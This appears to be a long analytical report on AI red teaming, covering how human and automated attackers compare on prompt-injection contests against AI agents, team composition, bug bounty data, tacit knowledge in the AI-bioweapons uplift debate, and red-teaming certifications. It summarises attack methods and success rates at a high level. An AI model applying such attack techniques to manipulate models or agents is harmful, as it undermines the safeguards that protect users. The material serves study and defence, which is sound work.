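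In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran alongside their automated attacks, participants attacked the same task with and without a defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. A filter that only blocks suspicious text is unlikely to make an agent more than twice as easy to attack. More probably, people reused attacks that had worked on the undefended version, or the people who attempted the defended version were better attackers.

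Duplicates raise success rates without adding to yield. *OpenRT* (2026), which compares automated attack methods, reports that one method succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2 with attacks that were all much alike, scoring 0.174 on a measure of variety. Another succeeded only 11% of the time but varied its attacks widely, so it might reveal more distinct flaws. Bug bounty programmes for ordinary software also waste effort on duplicate and invalid reports, according to *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023). The professionals in Lin and colleagues' study made 69 valid findings, but these contained only 49 distinct flaws.

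A successful attack may also matter little. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from one benchmark. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Another of the benchmark's "harmful" prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A tester who got the model to answer all of these would have a high success rate but would have found few problems worth fixing.

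The judge can favour one kind of tester too. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly fail half the time. A judge that is right about 80% of each system's outputs can report failure rates of 46% and 60% if its mistakes are mostly misses on one and mostly false alarms on the other. The same thing would happen at the hospital if a judge overlooked the wrong doses a pharmacist found but flagged every alarming paragraph a prompt hacker produced.

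### People and a search program on 29 scenarios

Nasr and colleagues compared people with a program more carefully, using the 29 scenarios that their competition and their search attack had in common. Each scenario paired a defence with an underlying model, and the attacker had to make an AI agent carry out a harmful action.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants, counted as one attacker | 100% |
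| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search attack, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
| The other two individuals who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The participants' 100% is not fairly comparable with the search attack's 69%. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, and up to about 500 people tried each one. The search attack had one run per scenario, with no restarts. Comparing the best result from hundreds of people with one run of a program is much like comparing 392 replies with one.

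Restarting the search attack could have made a large difference. If every failure had been bad luck, so that each run had a 69% chance of breaking each scenario, three independent runs would have broken about 97% of scenarios (1 − 0.31³). If the program could never have broken the scenarios it failed on, three runs would still have broken 69%. The true figure is probably in between. Nasr and colleagues say that results varied a lot from run to run and that several independent runs would plausibly help significantly.

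Comparing the program with individuals is fairer, but the gap is small. The program succeeded on 69% of the 29 scenarios (20) and the best person on 75% (about 22), a difference of roughly two scenarios. Only three people tried all 29, and they could spend more effort on some than on others. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was present, whereas the program received the filters' confidence scores. The competition paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge and deducted points for length, so people had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

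In the pooled result, people broke about nine scenarios that one run of the program did not. This is a good reason to use both, but it was a stronger one in 2025 than it is now, because GPT-Red has since beaten human attackers by a wide margin on another contest's scenarios. Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't make it universally better than human red teamers. They also plot successful attacks against the number of tokens the attacker used, which is a fairer way to compare two programs because it shows what each achieves with the same number of tokens.

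Pooling results from different red teamers is the right way to measure how vulnerable a system is, since a real attacker needs only one success. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, combines attacks from several programs with those from seven expert red teamers, and counts a target as broken if any of them broke it. The experts spent 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. The combined figure helps someone decide whether to rely on the defence, but it doesn't show whether the $20,000 would have been better spent on computing.

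### How individual chances combine

To choose a team, the hospital needs to know how its members' chances add up. Let pᵢ be the chance that tester i finds a given flaw. If the testers succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is the product of their individual chances of missing it. The chance that the team finds it is therefore

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a system has wording flaws, which anyone can recognise once the model misbehaves, and biology flaws, which normally only a biologist would recognise. A generalist has a 0.10 chance of finding any given wording flaw and a 0.005 chance of finding any given biology flaw. A biologist's chances are 0.02 and 0.25.

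| Team (invented example) | Chance of finding a wording flaw | Chance of finding a biology flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ten generalists | 65% | 5% |
| Nine generalists, one biologist | 62% | 28% |
| Eight generalists, two biologists | 59% | 46% |
| Ten biologists | 18% | 94% |
| Four generalists, two biologists | 37% | 45% |

Replacing two of the ten generalists with biologists lowers the detection rate for wording flaws by about 6 percentage points and raises it for biology flaws by about 41. The mixed team would find more flaws in total unless wording flaws were more than about six times as common as biology flaws. The case for the mixed team is stronger if biology flaws are also more serious.

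The last row assumes that a biologist costs three times as much as a generalist. The budget for ten generalists then pays for four generalists and two biologists, and this mixed team finds more flaws than the ten generalists only if wording flaws are less than about 1.4 times as common as biology flaws. Comparing teams of the same size could therefore lead to a different choice of team than comparing teams with the same budget.

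### Shared tricks

The formula assumes that testers fail independently of one another. This is often false for prompt hackers, who learn from each other's screenshots and reuse each other's templates. If ten people try the same trick and it doesn't work, the team has effectively made only one attempt.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every generalist knows the same tricks. The tricks give each one a 50% chance of finding each flaw in a certain fifth of the wording flaws, and no chance of finding the rest. Each generalist still finds 10% of wording flaws on average, but ten of them together now find 0.2 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or about 20%, instead of 65%. Eight of them also find about 20%, so a team that replaces two generalists with biologists finds almost as many wording flaws as before. Shared tricks therefore strengthen the argument for a mixed team.

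Biologists who trained on the same textbooks may also tend to find the same flaws. If two biologists always found the same flaws, together they would find 25% of biology flaws, the same as one alone, instead of the 44% that the formula gives.

Programs can also narrow their own search. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three runs of an attacker that learned from its results. By the twelfth round, its success rate was higher than at the start, but the variety of its attacks on each target behaviour had fallen by 37% to 39%, partly because the length of the attacks had changed. Someone tracking only the success rate would have missed this loss of variety.

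A client can check for overlap by recording which red teamer found each flaw. In Lin and colleagues' study, most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but their findings otherwise overlapped little. People in the same profession can therefore find quite different flaws, though the overlap may have been smaller because the network was very large and they looked at different machines.

### What bug bounties show about adding searchers

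Bug bounties offer much more data on what happens as more people search, though mostly for ordinary software. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a site that connects companies with outside security researchers. The number of flaws found in a programme grew roughly as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so twice as many researchers would find about 2.1 times as many flaws.

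Individual researchers ran out of flaws to find much faster than the crowd did. The probability that a researcher found a kth flaw in the same programme fell roughly as k to the power −1.85, which makes a second find about 28% as likely as a first, and a fourth about 8% as likely. Rewards rose for later finds, but not by enough to make up for the falling odds, so researchers had good reason to move to other programmes. In the simplest of Maillart and colleagues' statistical models, each new programme was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme in the month it launched.

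Maillart and colleagues explain this pattern with a theory of software testing in which each person's mix of skills and habits of mind exposes some flaws and not others, and people can't easily change that mix. Once someone has found the flaws that suit them, a newcomer is more likely to find the next one. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to spend more on recruiting new people than on keeping those who have done well. They criticise Uber for using its bug bounty to select a small group of experts to hire, because this treats security researchers as substitutes when they are complements.

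The advice is plausible, but the data don't fully establish it. Nobody assigned researchers to programmes at random, and a company with more software, and so more flaws, probably attracts more people. The exponent of 1.10 suggests that something like this happened. Under the team formula, each additional tester with the same skills adds less than the one before, because the team has already found some of the same flaws. An exponent above 1 means that each additional tester came with a larger increase in finds than the one before, so adding people probably wasn't the only cause of the increase. Researchers may also have found fewer flaws over time partly because they left for programmes that paid better. Maillart and colleagues had no data on how long anyone spent searching.

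The study also didn't compare professions. It supports hiring more people and replacing some of them from time to time. It supports adding a pharmacist to a group of prompt hackers only indirectly, assuming a pharmacist differs from them more than they differ from each other.

### A study that could settle the question

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned different types of tester to the same AI system and compared what they found. Feffer and colleagues varied the instructions in their simulations but held the attacker's expertise fixed.

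The existing comparisons fall short in different ways. *Don't Listen To Me* grouped its self-rated novices and experts by whether they could use ChatGPT to write attacks, so it compared tools, not professions. RAND's single cell of jailbreakers was added to an exercise about attack plans. Lin and colleagues' human testers all came from one profession.

Experimenters can't randomly assign people a profession, but they can recruit people from each profession and randomly decide who works with whom. In one workable design, the organisers would recruit 60 generalists, 60 domain experts, 60 security specialists and 60 machine learning researchers, using written criteria for each group. If the system being tested were a hospital assistant, the domain experts would be pharmacists and physicians. The organisers would draw 12 people at random from each group to form 12 mixed teams, each with one person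 from every group. The remaining 48 people in each group would form 12 teams of four within their own profession. That makes 60 teams of five types.

Every team would attack an identical copy of the assistant, with the same invented patient records and instructions. Each person would have ten hours, and each team the same allowance of queries and computing. The organisers would assign targets for eight of those hours, so that no team could improve its results by sticking to easy ones. Red teamers would choose their own targets for the other two hours, because choosing good targets is part of their expertise. An automated attacker should also take part, with 12 independent runs and a budget that includes the time people spent setting it up.

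Before grading, someone outside the study would rewrite the findings in a standard form and remove any sign of who made them. A pharmacist's report would otherwise be easy to recognise. Graders from all four fields would then try to reproduce each finding and rate its severity on a scale fixed in advance. They would merge two findings if the same repair would fix both. They should also read a random sample of the conversations the testers had not reported, to catch flaws the testers missed.

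The main result would be the number of distinct, valid and serious flaws each team finds. The organisers should report it per hour and per dollar, since the professions charge different rates. They should also report how many flaws only one group found, and which group, because a profession with a low total might still be the only one to find a particular kind of flaw.

At about $139 an hour, the rate for the experts in *Render Before Reading*, the 2,400 hours of testing would cost roughly $333,000, before paying the graders. A study of this size could reliably detect only fairly large differences. Lin and colleagues' professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. If teams varied by the same amount, 12 teams per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about four flaws between two groups. Detecting a difference of two would take about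 50 teams per group and cost about $1.4 million.

In a cheaper version, everyone would work alone and the organisers would combine the findings afterwards. With 60 people from each profession, they could work out what thousands of hypothetical teams would have found, and see how much the professions' findings overlap. They would not learn whether a pharmacist and a prompt hacker find more when they can talk to each other.

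## How tacit knowledge passes between experts, testers and models

If the hospital's pharmacist and prompt hacker work side by side for two weeks, each will probably learn things from the other that neither would have thought to write down. The pharmacist may feel that a dose is wrong before working out why. The prompt hacker may sense from the wording of a refusal that the model is close to complying. Skill that its holder can't fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, summed up the idea in the 1960s by saying that we can know more than we can tell. People usually learn this kind of skill by practising beside someone who has it.

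Red teaming depends partly on tacit knowledge, and how much matters to anyone who wants to teach it, test people on it or automate it. Courses and manuals can only convey what someone has managed to write down.

### Lasers built from articles

In the best-known study of tacit knowledge, *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at each of a small set of laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had built one in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The laser was fairly cheap, and someone who had made one before could build the simpler version in a few days. It was easy to tell whether the knowledge had passed from one laboratory to another by whether the new laser worked.

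In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins recalls that the journals had very good information on building the laser, but that everyone who worked only from articles failed. They followed the circuit diagram and put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long. The long wire had too much inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current) for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laboratory built an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode, as they had seen others do.

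The length of a wire is easy to write down once somebody knows it matters. Collins thought other tacit knowledge might be impossible to write down even in principle. A teacher can tell pupils to "change side, change sign" when they solve an equation, but can't give them complete rules for using the letter x. The letter means the same in chalk as in ink, though a capital X sometimes means something else. A list of such rules would become a list of every past use of x, and still wouldn't tell a pupil how to use it next time.

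Red teaming probably involves both explicit and tacit knowledge. A tester who discovers that hidden instructions work better in long emails than in short ones can tell a colleague in one sentence. Knowing when to give up on an attack is closer to tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words.

### Talking about a field and working in it

In the mid-1990s Collins began spending long periods with physicists who study gravitational waves. He wasn't a physicist, but by the end of the decade he was joining their technical arguments. In 2000 he argued heatedly with the director of LIGO, a project to build very large detectors, about whether the physicists understood the instruments' noise well enough to go ahead.

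Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work. The ability to do the work is contributory expertise. They argue that a person can become fluent through conversation alone and then make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's. In the strongest version of their theory, no language-only test could distinguish the two kinds of expert.

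They call this a conjecture and admit it is hard to prove or disprove. They tested it with blind people in an imitation game, where participants try to pass as members of another group, and were surprised not to find the limit they expected. They also suspect that fluency fades or becomes distorted without regular contact with people who do the work.

A red teamer needs contributory expertise in attacking models, since someone who can only discuss jailbreaks won't produce any. In the field where harm could occur, interactional expertise may often be enough. A prompt hacker who had spent years among hospital pharmacists could choose good targets and might catch many wrong doses without ever having dispensed a drug. But Collins needed years to become fluent in physics. Someone who has spent two weeks with a pharmacist may know only enough vocabulary to convince other prompt hackers.

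If Collins and Evans are right, an interview or written test can't show whether a candidate can do the work, which is a good argument for practical exams. Developers face the same problem when they test a model. When it scores well compared with specialists on written biology questions, they learn how well it handles the language of biology, but not whether a beginner could do an experiment by following its advice.

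### The dispute over biological weapons

Some biosecurity researchers think this gap greatly limits how much AI can help a would-be attacker. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, relies partly on Soviet history. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to achieve production. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments, and the result differed from the original.

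She distinguishes personal knowledge, which can be entirely unconscious, from communal knowledge, which a team creates together and no member fully has. AI-written instructions contain neither kind, and they may contain errors that a user without the relevant skills wouldn't notice. She adds that most assessments test only whether AI helps someone design a dangerous organism, although turning an organism into a weapon takes several further stages that require different skills.

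Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, estimate how long a beginner would need for each:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
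| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, so inexperience offers little protection. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people had teachers, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says beginners need them. The paper's example of teenagers growing gene-edited bacteria at home is more relevant, though it is only an anecdote.

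In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) also think that relying on tacit knowledge creates a false sense of security. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. This is good evidence that a determined person can learn difficult laboratory work, but it is weaker evidence about biological work, because organisms, unlike chemicals, can die or mutate when handled badly.

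The two sides are partly discussing different projects. A state programme that produces weapons in a factory needs much more communal knowledge than someone with a smaller aim. The disagreement therefore depends on how much a small group would need, and neither Soviet history nor the number of biology graduates can settle that.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested beginners in a real laboratory, and describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people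 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI beforehand, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

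The trial's nine successes are too few to show much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from 2025 models, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

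More than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to grow cells, a skill that was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge learned from a mentor. This fits Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This makes sense if part of the difficulty was like the laser builders', since a video can show where somebody puts their hands without anyone having to describe it.

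AI helped novices far more with work on a computer than it did in the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices written and programming tasks in biology, some lasting up to 13 hours, and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so comparing 4.16 with the laboratory trial's 1.42 doesn't show how much hands-on skill matters. The laboratory tasks also included computer work, some of which went wrong.

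Rodriguez and colleagues went back to the participants' notebooks to find out where they had failed. In one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the correct ones. But many had requested several options, including wrong ones, and only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempts. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate for the hands-on work was up to 41% (12 of 29), compared with the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

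Of the 48 people who failed, 31 had chosen the wrong materials or method, a choice they could have got right at a computer. Some of them might have failed later anyway, but these mistakes shouldn't count as evidence that laboratory skill was the barrier. The mistakes support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices can't recognise bad advice. That inability offers less protection as models give better advice, and 2026 models did give better advice when Rodriguez and colleagues tested them.

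The trial therefore provides little reassurance about current models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* suggests running such trials every six months, and says that people who can run them well are scarcer than money. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether the trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

### Learning from partners and teammates

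Red teamers' skill can get lost between one person and another, even though it isn't manual. Pairing a domain expert with a prompter probably preserves the most, because each can correct the other immediately. Suppose the prompter shows a pharmacist an alarming answer about a common painkiller, and the pharmacist says a less striking answer further down is more worrying. The prompter learns something about which errors matter that the pharmacist might never have put in a briefing. If they keep working together, the prompter will gradually gain interactional expertise in pharmacy. But much of this knowledge stays with the two of them, and the hospital loses it when their contracts end.

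Experts can also pass on knowledge that doesn't suit an AI product. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One worked on a therapy chatbot with advice from psychologists, who knew about therapy but not about how people behave with a chatbot. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI asked the questions, so the developers shortened the questionnaires.

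Apprenticeship in a team lasts longer, and newcomers learn from people who do the same job. They can see which attacks a senior colleague abandons after two messages and which they pursue all afternoon. New methods also spread quickly. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees needed a lot of convincing misinformation to test a system, and realised that ChatGPT could rewrite one good example in many ways. He suggested this to his team, and they all adopted it.

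A team can build up communal knowledge in this way, but tends to lose it when its members separate. Apprentices also pick up their seniors' blind spots. Another interviewee said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws where the training suggests, which makes them less creative.

There may also be too few experienced people to learn from. More than half of the interviewees had been red teaming for less than a year, and one worked in a team made up entirely of part-time interns.

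### Writing the skill down

A grading rubric makes it possible to apply an expert's judgement to many more answers than the expert could read. Persaud and colleagues used automated grading in biology because human experts are often costly and slow. A rubric records what the expert expected to see, but it usually omits what seemed too obvious to mention. A pharmacist might write that a dose must fall within the recommended range and not add "unless the patient's kidneys are failing", because any pharmacist would know that. An automatic grader would then pass an answer that could harm a patient with kidney failure. The pharmacist could keep adding exceptions, but the list would never be complete, for the same reason that Collins's rules for x would never be complete.

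A rubric also hides disagreement like that among the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, because someone has to choose one view before a program can apply it.

Lists of banned words are the crudest way to pass on tacit knowledge. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees tested a government chatbot against a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by agencies and by companies that monitor the internet. Another belonged to a team of four who divided up a similar list and discussed only the words on it. Such a list records which words have worried somebody, but not why, so it doesn't help a tester recognise the same harm in different words.

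Written playbooks pass on the order of work, the main families of attack and what to record. They seem to help beginners. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which prompt templates improved the performance of people who weren't expert red teamers. Playbooks are less useful for deciding what to try on a particular model, and in the agent competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, knowing the names of tactics hardly seemed to matter.

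Playbooks about attacks also go out of date, because developers can read them too. A manager told one person interviewed by Ren and colleagues to use his imagination, since engineers would already have blocked any strategy documented online. The manager was probably too optimistic, given how many published defences Nasr and colleagues broke. A sensible team would try the old attacks and then look for new ones.

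Annotated examples might teach more of the skill than rules do. Nintil's *Scaling tacit knowledge* proposes that people could become experts faster by studying a large library of examples with their context. It presents this as a hypothesis to test, with only indirect evidence. For red teaming, the library would need whole transcripts, including failed attempts, with notes on what the tester was thinking at each step. Most of the attackers Inie and colleagues interviewed kept poor records, so someone would have to collect this material deliberately.

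### Passing human attacks to a model

Developers can also use a collection of human attacks to train or prompt an automated attacker. OpenAI did a simple version of this when it had GPT-4 write variations on red teamers' prompts for DALL-E 3. One interviewee, a university researcher, thought experts in each field would have to write the first examples, because an automated tool needs something to start from.

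The agents in *Claudini*, for instance, beat the best published attack on one safety filter by 80% to 48%, but did much worse when they started with only one earlier method. The stock of human ideas clearly helped them, but those ideas were already published as algorithms, which are the easiest part of an attacker's knowledge to pass on. The result doesn't show that a model could pick up a prompt hacker's intuition the same way.

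A collection of successful attacks preserves wording that worked, and a model can produce thousands of variations on it. But the collection leaves out the failed attempts, and with them the reasons for each change the attacker made. Training a model only on the successes is roughly like giving someone a photograph of a working laser without telling them which parts matter. An attacker model that learns from rewards, such as GPT-Red, can partly make up for this by failing many times itself, but people still have to decide which failures count.

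The people who assemble a collection also pass on their idea of harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* compares several widely used collections. One from Anthropic, with about 38,000 items, defines harm by people's preferences between answers, while AdvBench, with 500, defines it as a violation of a model's safety constraints. The study's interviews suggest that makers of such collections often overlook the situation, the type of interaction and the particular user. An attacker trained on single English prompts could become very good at them without learning to mislead a model slowly over a long conversation in another language.

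### What 17 red teamers said about their workplaces

People learn red teaming by trying something and seeing what happens, but their employers can interfere with this. Ren and colleagues found that testing usually began after developers had built the product, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding would be expensive to fix. One interviewee's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the red team should let the defenders win. Another interviewee's team found it could get into the back end of a weather prediction system and pause its sensors. Managers told the team to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. A junior tester on that team would have learned which findings annoy managers without learning whether a repair worked.

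Other employers wanted only enough testing to satisfy regulators. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the least compliant and the safest would offer customers a poorer product.

Red teams also tended to have little power. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days reading or viewing harmful material. At one company, managers gradually gave the testing of AI-generated pornography to women after men had complained about it or left. Testers who leave for reasons like these take with them any knowledge they never wrote down.

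The interviews lasted 46 minutes on average, and the researchers found some participants by asking others for names. All 17 participants worked in China, and five were university researchers, so the study can't show how common these problems are elsewhere. But the incentive to avoid expensive findings just before a launch isn't unique to China.

### Does automation erode skill?

Zhang, Suh and colleagues argue in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) that heavy automation could weaken the people who do red teaming. They draw a comparison with content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from online platforms. Companies automated moderation to save money and cover more posts. The researchers suggest this may have pressured moderators to work faster without better support. The software could also flag harmless posts, which left moderators with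 more to review and less time for cases that needed judgement.

The researchers fear that red teaming will go the same way if companies treat human time only as a cost. Testers would lose the ability to make real decisions about their work, have fewer chances to develop skill, and be less able to oversee the programs. The researchers want tools that make people better at the job, such as training material that introduces disturbing content gradually, or software that writes variations on an expert's prompts.

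This is an argument by analogy, with no measurement of whether any red teamer became less skilled. Red teaming also differs from moderation because finding new kinds of attack is a large part of the job. The interviewee who had ChatGPT rewrite misinformation chose the examples himself, and said his small red team then began leading the exercises that the defenders used to lead. In his case, automation seems to have given the testers more agency.

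Few of the red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed were at risk of relying too much on automation. Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated tools but avoided the existing ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The interviews took place before the much stronger automated attackers of 2026 appeared, so testers today may be more willing to hand work over to such tools.

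The risk is probably greatest for beginners. Programs take over the easy, repetitive attacks first, and beginners use those attacks to learn how a model refuses and what gets past its refusals. Experienced testers can direct a program well because they once did that work by hand. If the hospital wants testers like that in five years, it could ask its junior testers to attack the assistant themselves for a day before they see what the program found. This would cost a day's wages, and comparing their results with the program's would show the juniors what they had missed.

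## What personal certifications test and what they miss

The hospital can't watch every applicant attack a model for two weeks, so it will probably look at their certificates. Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) reports that employers often treat certificates from ISC2, a large non-profit certifier of security professionals, as a proxy for knowledge and experience. How good a proxy a certificate is depends on what the exam tests, who takes it and whether the answers have leaked.

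### How to build a sound certificate

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people, from welders to data protection officers. The third edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026), replaced the 2012 edition in March. Certifiers have to meet the standard only if they want accreditation under it.

The certifier starts by analysing the job. INAB's *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, a guide from Ireland's accreditation board, lists the steps: identify the tasks, work out what competence each requires, decide on any prerequisites, check that the exam matches, and choose when holders must renew. For AI red teaming, the tasks would be roughly those in the hospital's engagement, from choosing threats to writing the report. The certifier might well conclude that AI red teaming is several jobs and needs several certificates.

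The exam then has to be valid, which means it measures what the certifier intends, and reliable, which means scores don't depend on the day, the place or the examiner. A reliable exam can still be invalid, as a spelling test would be for choosing red teamers even if it gave each candidate the same score every time. ISO's draft of the new edition (2025) also requires evidence that different versions of an exam are equally difficult.

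Setting a pass mark also takes some work. In one common method, a panel of practitioners estimates the chance that a barely competent candidate would get each question right. If those chances average 0.67, the pass mark is 67%. GIAC, a certifier that works with the security training company SANS Institute, reports that it used a standard-setting study to arrive at a 67% pass mark for a new AI exam.

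Certificates also need to expire. INAB describes certificates that last three years. Under ISO's draft, a certifier setting this period must consider how fast the technology is changing and how much damage an incompetent holder could do. By those criteria, three years looks long for AI red teaming. Someone who passed an exam at the end of 2023 would have prepared on models like GPT-4, when most of the agents that red teamers now attack didn't exist yet.

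The last requirement is to keep teaching apart from examining. A company that sells both a course and its exam earns more if its students pass, and its teachers may know the questions. ISO's final draft, *Conformity assessment* (2025), says that offering both "constitutes a threat to impartiality", but allows it if the certifier controls the risk. The certifier must not suggest that buying its course gives candidates an advantage, and whoever decides to certify a candidate must not have taught or examined them. *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons* (Anastasopoulos, 2026) summarises the change since 2012 as a move from fixed rules on this separation to evidence that it works. It also says that AI alone may not decide who passes.

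### Multiple choice and practical exams

In one of CREST's sample questions, candidates must identify which number (168 bits) is not a valid key length for AES, a standard method of encryption. Someone could memorize this from a list without having broken into a computer system. Multiple-choice exams are cheap to mark and can cover a wide syllabus, but they mostly test whether a candidate knows the language of the field, which Collins and Evans would call interactional expertise.

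The best-known practical alternative is the OSCP, a penetration testing certificate from the training company OffSec. Candidates get 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into six machines on a private network while a proctor watches remotely. Three machines stand alone and are worth 20 points each, half for getting in and half for taking full control. The other three form a linked Windows network worth 40 points, and the candidate starts with one employee's username and password. The pass mark is 70. Candidates then have 24 hours to submit a report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every attack, and they can lose all the points for a machine if the documentation is too thin.

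This tests contributory expertise, at least for one kind of work. It leaves out much of a real engagement, since candidates don't have to negotiate the scope or worry about crashing a ward's computers. They also know that every target has a way in, whereas a tester at the hospital has to decide when to stop looking.

CREST's infrastructure exam consists of an hour of multiple choice, a two-hour written scenario about scoping, risk and reporting, and a three-hour practical. Candidates must score about two-thirds on each part, so excellent hacking can't make up for poor reporting. CREST's assessors mark the scenario by hand, and software marks the practical. Until 2024, the practical lasted six hours and included the scenario, and candidates took it in a hotel on their own laptops. The new version runs in test centres on supplied machines, which makes it easier to standardise but less like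 the job.

CREST says a pass indicates at least five or six years' experience, though it requires no experience to sit the exam. It also says the UK's National Cyber Security Centre accepts the certificate for CHECK, the government's penetration testing scheme. The certificate lasts three years, according to an earlier notice from CREST (2022).

Practical exams contain so few tasks that chance can decide who passes. Suppose an exam has six equal tasks and a candidate needs four to pass. Someone who can do 60% of such tasks, and so shouldn't pass, will pass about 54% of the time. Someone who can do 75% of them will fail about 17% of the time. With 60 tasks and a pass mark of 40, those errors fall to about 18% and 5%. These figures assume that each task is an independent draw. A practical exam is probably more valid than a written one but less reliable, which is a good reason to combine them,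 as CREST does.

### AI certificates in late 2026

Most certificates in AI red teaming are less than a year old. Hack The Box launched one in April (*Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE*, 2026). OffSec says the first exam dates for its AI certificate were in July. Learn Prompting, the company behind the HackAPrompt contest, offers an exam for its *AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+)*. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, has added AI credentials, including the AAISM, for people who already hold senior credentials (O*NET OnLine, *Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM)*).

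| Certificate | Exam | Main subject | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRTP+ (Learn Prompting) | 24-hour practical | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and defences | None stated |
| OSAI and OSAI+ (OffSec) | 24-hour practical, then a report | Attacks on a company network that contains AI systems | OSAI never expires; OSAI+ lasts three years |
| COAE (Hack The Box) | Seven-day practical | Attacks on models, training data and AI applications | None stated |
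| GOAA (GIAC) | Two hours, 56 questions, some in a lab | Using AI to attack other systems | 36 training credits or a new exam |
| AAISM (ISACA) | Exam for holders of a senior security certificate | Managing AI security | Every three years |

The AIRTP+ most closely matches the work of a generalist prompt hacker. Learn Prompting sells one attempt for $299, or two attempts and a recorded course for $1,199. It doesn't claim to follow ISO/IEC 17024, which is meant to prevent course buyers from getting advantages like the second attempt.

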